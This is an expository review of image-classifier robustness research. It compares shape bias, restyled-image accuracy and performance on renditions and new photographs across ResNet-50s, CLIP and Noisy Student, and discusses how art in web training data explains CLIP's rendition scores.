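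On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points, far more than any model achieved on ImageNetV2. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and improved on its own baseline by 5.7. The correlation between robustness to corruption and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 across all the models, but 0.76 among those that used robustness methods other than adversarial training. The paper gives no such correlation for restyled images.

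### Forty-eight networks with the same architecture

A comparison of 204 models mixes differences in architecture, training data and training method. Gavrikov and Keuper removed the first two differences by using only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet or altered versions of it. Their 48 networks include 15 from a series trained on pixel-norm attacks of increasing strength, 12 trained with various image alterations, 10 trained with modern recipes and 3 trained on restyled images.

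They sorted the tests into four groups and averaged the accuracies within each:

- **Ordinary accuracy:** ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and a relabelled version of ImageNet's validation set.
- **Robustness:** two collections of corrupted images, and ImageNet-A.
- **Concepts:** ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and 16-category restyled images.
- **Adversarial robustness:** accuracy under PGD.

They then calculated rank correlations, which compare how two measures rank the networks. The value is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

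Results on most of the tests were correlated. ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other tests once the researchers excluded restyled images and PGD, which didn't fit the pattern. Accuracy on a set of ten unfamiliar corruptions had a slightly higher average correlation, 0.83, but it didn't track accuracy on restyled images or PGD either.

Across the published scores of the individual networks, accuracy on restyled images has a rank correlation of about 0.55 with accuracy on ImageNet-R, 0.3 with ImageNet-Sketch and −0.2 with ImageNetV2. Networks that do well on restyled images thus tend to do better on renditions, but not on new photographs.

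These correlations don't control for ordinary accuracy. Comparing pairs of networks with nearly the same ImageNet score controls for it better. In this table, "self-supervised" means the network learned most of its features without labels. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ImageNet | Restyled images | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (MoCo v3) | 74.6 | 35.5 | 62.0 | 37.1 | 25.5 |
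| Photographs and restyled images | 74.6 | 91.0 | 62.4 | 41.6 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 34.4 | 63.7 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 57.5 | 63.7 | 46.8 | 32.6 |

In the first pair, one network led the other by more than 55 points on restyled images, but by about 4 points on renditions and sketches and almost nothing on new photographs. In the second pair, a network that led by 23 points on restyled images led by 11 points on renditions and 9 on sketches. So the network that did best on restyled images did not do best on renditions.

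Training on Stylized-ImageNet probably prepares a network for the restyled test specifically, so its 91% score is weak evidence of how well it handles other changes of style. A score of 57.5% from a network that was not trained on restyled images is better evidence that it can handle changes in surface appearance in general.

### Shape bias in the same networks

Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs, with no marked exceptions. The most accurate network, trained with a modern recipe, scored 80.3% on ImageNet and had a shape bias of 17%. The network with the strongest shape bias, 81%, scored 60.2%.

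Adversarially trained networks differed from the rest on the other three groups of tests. On some of these tests, their accuracy rose with shape bias up to a point and then fell. As the limit on pixel changes in training rose from 0.5/255 to 8/255, shape bias rose steadily from 37% to 72%, while accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 39.4% to a peak of 41.0% and then fell to 34.8%. The adversarially trained networks with a shape bias of roughly 50% did best on the concept tests and under adversarial attack.

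Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only with the concepts group, and only moderately. Gavrikov and Keuper find this intuitive because renditions lack the textures of ImageNet photographs. But the result is partly circular, since restyled images make up a third of that group. The network trained only on restyled images averages 53.7% on concepts, compared with 45.6% for the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Yet it scores lower than that network on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

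The result on ImageNet-A was the opposite. Only networks that strongly favoured texture did noticeably better, which is surprising if reliance on texture makes such photographs hard. But favouring texture wasn't enough on its own, since the network with the weakest shape bias, 13%, scored about 10 points lower than another with a shape bias of 17%.

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains generalisation. They tested two other differences between networks and people, the use of fine and coarse detail and the range of detail where noise disturbs recognition, and neither explained generalisation. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet gave results similar to those for ResNet-50. The overall conclusion agrees with controlled experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, in which edge maps raised shape bias without improving corruption robustness.

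Many of the 48 networks are similar to one another. The adversarially trained ones differ only in the kind and strength of the attack, and several of the modern recipes are closely related. A correlation across all 48 can therefore come largely from differences between a few families. For example, the negative correlation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy comes partly from having adversarially trained networks at one end and modern recipes at the other.

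Shape bias can also rise because a network has been damaged. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ImageNet-trained ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As accuracy on photographs fell, shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. On Kim and colleagues' own benchmark, the networks got worse at recognising both shape and texture. If strong adversarial training does something similar, the resulting networks' high shape bias and low accuracy have a common cause, and neither causes the other.

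### CLIP and Noisy Student

Larger models trained on more data show an even wider gap between restyled images and renditions. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared many kinds of models, including several versions of CLIP.

Their headline scores seem to show a trade-off between robustness to natural and artificial shifts. The largest CLIP model they tested scored 93.8 on natural shifts and 67.6 on artificial ones, while Noisy Student scored 80.7 and 81.9. Each score is the model's average accuracy on a group of shifted test sets, as a percentage of its ImageNet accuracy, so it is neither a raw accuracy nor a measure of effective robustness. The natural group consists of ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The artificial group consists of two versions of ImageNet-C, plus Stylized-ImageNet.

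Dividing by ImageNet accuracy favours models that are less accurate on ImageNet. Noisy Student and CLIP had similar average accuracies on the natural sets, 71.3% and 72.4%. CLIP's score is higher mainly because its ImageNet accuracy is 76.2%, compared with 88.3% for Noisy Student. (The accuracies in the paper's appendix give CLIP a score of about 95, slightly more than the printed 93.8.) The ratio also compares test sets with different numbers of classes. CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, which is possible partly because ImageNet-R has 200 classes instead of 1,000.

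The artificial score mostly measures accuracy on corrupted images, since restyled images contribute only a third of it. The separate accuracies, all top-1 percentages, are more useful here.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 68.5 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 57.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 86.4 | 57.9 | 79.9 | 59.1 | 37.7 |
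| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | 85.2 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 67.7 | 87.7 | 59.6 | 35.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 32.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 63.3 | 44.0 | 69.3 | 42.4 | 21.3 |

The smaller CLIP model and ResNet-34 are within half a point of each other on restyled images, but the CLIP model is 33 points ahead on ImageNet-R. The larger CLIP model scores highest in the table on renditions and sketches but only fourth-highest on restyled images. Noisy Student leads on restyled images by 17 points and comes third on both renditions and sketches.

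Among these models, accuracy on restyled images is a poor predictor of accuracy on real artworks. Feuer and colleagues do not settle why, but they mention that Noisy Student's training included altered images and that adding such images to CLIP's training might help. That would fit the ResNet-50 results, where training on images altered without style transfer substantially raised accuracy on restyled images.

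The paper calls a model robust if it has at least 75% ImageNet accuracy and keeps at least 90% of it under shift. Three models met this standard on the natural sets, and none did on the artificial ones. All three were large networks trained for a long time on image–text pairs, with at least 400 million examples. Three models are too few to show which of these factors mattered.

Other work narrows down the possible sources of CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) examined versions of CLIP trained on different data and reports that those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures had no effective robustness. They typically lost more than half of their accuracy under natural shifts, much like ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions isn't enough. The number of images doesn't explain the robustness either. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image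 Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining candidate is the content of the training images.

### Art in the training data

If a model was trained on pictures from the web, its training data may include artworks like those in ImageNet-R. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for CLIP.

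The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images that kept fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on these labels, then ran the classifiers on LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million captioned web images with near-duplicates removed. At least 7.9% of these images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With less strict classifier settings, the figures were 13.9% and 1.2%.

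The researchers next trained the same CLIP model from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, such as photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five natural and seven rendition test sets.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
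| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The proportion lost stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not close the gap.

The filter that produced the natural-only set also removed ambiguous pictures, such as collages, and their removal could have lowered the model's accuracy. The second row makes this unlikely, because its training set also lacks the ambiguous pictures, and adding renditions was enough to restore the accuracy.

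This is strong evidence that CLIP does well on artworks largely because it has seen many artworks. That exposure doesn't explain its robustness to new kinds of photograph, since the model trained on natural images alone had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as one trained on unfiltered web data. Some other property of web photographs must account for that.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test their models on Stylized-ImageNet, but their result could plausibly explain CLIP's uneven scores in the earlier table. A model that has learned what drawn and painted cats look like will do well on ImageNet-R. It has no particular advantage on a cat photograph that AdaIN has covered with unrelated brushwork, because few pictures on the web look like that. A model that had learned to ignore texture should do well on both kinds of image.

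Training on one style can still help a model classify images in another. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet pictures plus images in a varying number of other styles, then tested them on sketches. Adding clip art and paintings helped considerably, while infographics and quick doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. More varied training data was better overall, but the models were still less accurate than one trained on similar pictures of the test classes. The benefit seems to depend on which styles are in the training data as well as how many.

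Effective robustness is also hard to compare between models with different training data. It measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images. The CLIP models look more robust when ImageNet is the standard test, but the ImageNet models look more robust when the standard test is built from YFCC. This is because models score lower on a standard test that differs from their training data, which lowers their predicted accuracy on shifted images and makes it easier to exceed. Comparisons among models trained only on ImageNet avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give more weight to the ResNet-50 results than to CLIP's.

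### Why studies reach different conclusions

Some studies find that models with more shape bias generalise better. For example, *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a training method that directs a network towards the contours of objects. Shape bias rose with this method, and so did average accuracy on the 17 test sets from the 2021 comparison of people and machines.

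The choice of tests probably explains part of this agreement. One of the 17 sets is the cue-conflict images, where a shape answer counts as correct, so a stronger shape bias directly raises the average. Others contain silhouettes, edge drawings and restyled images, in which texture is missing or misleading. None of the sets contains new, unaltered photographs. A method can do well on these sets and still make no difference on ImageNetV2, as happened with several of the ResNet-50s.

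*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) reports that networks trained on restyled images were more robust than the same networks trained on shuffled patches. Shuffling destroys an object's overall shape, so this comparison shows that networks trained without shape information are fragile. It doesn't show that restyled images are better training data than ordinary photographs.

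Architecture is another source of disagreement. Vision transformers tend to have a stronger shape bias than older CNNs, but they are also often trained with better recipes and more data, so any of these differences could explain any improvement in generalisation. Kim and colleagues found that the relationship between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy changes direction depending on whether architecture or training varies. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations from earlier work disappeared once they held the architecture fixed.

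More training data doesn't reliably increase shape bias either. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images. It generally performed better than the ordinary version, but both had a shape bias of 21% on the cue-conflict test.

All these comparisons use everyday objects, and their natural shifts are mostly new photographs, video frames and artworks. Mussard and colleagues defended style transfer as a test for a different kind of shift, such as a new staining method in pathology or a change of season in aerial photographs. These shifts change the surfaces of objects but not the objects themselves, which is much closer to what AdaIN does. Restyled accuracy might predict robustness to such changes better than it predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2. To find out, researchers would need to take many models with the same training data and similar ordinary accuracy,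 and score them on restyled and real images from the same field. Shape bias may be less relevant in those fields. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that it isn't obvious why favouring shape should help a classifier detect melanoma, where colour and surface pattern may be part of the diagnosis.
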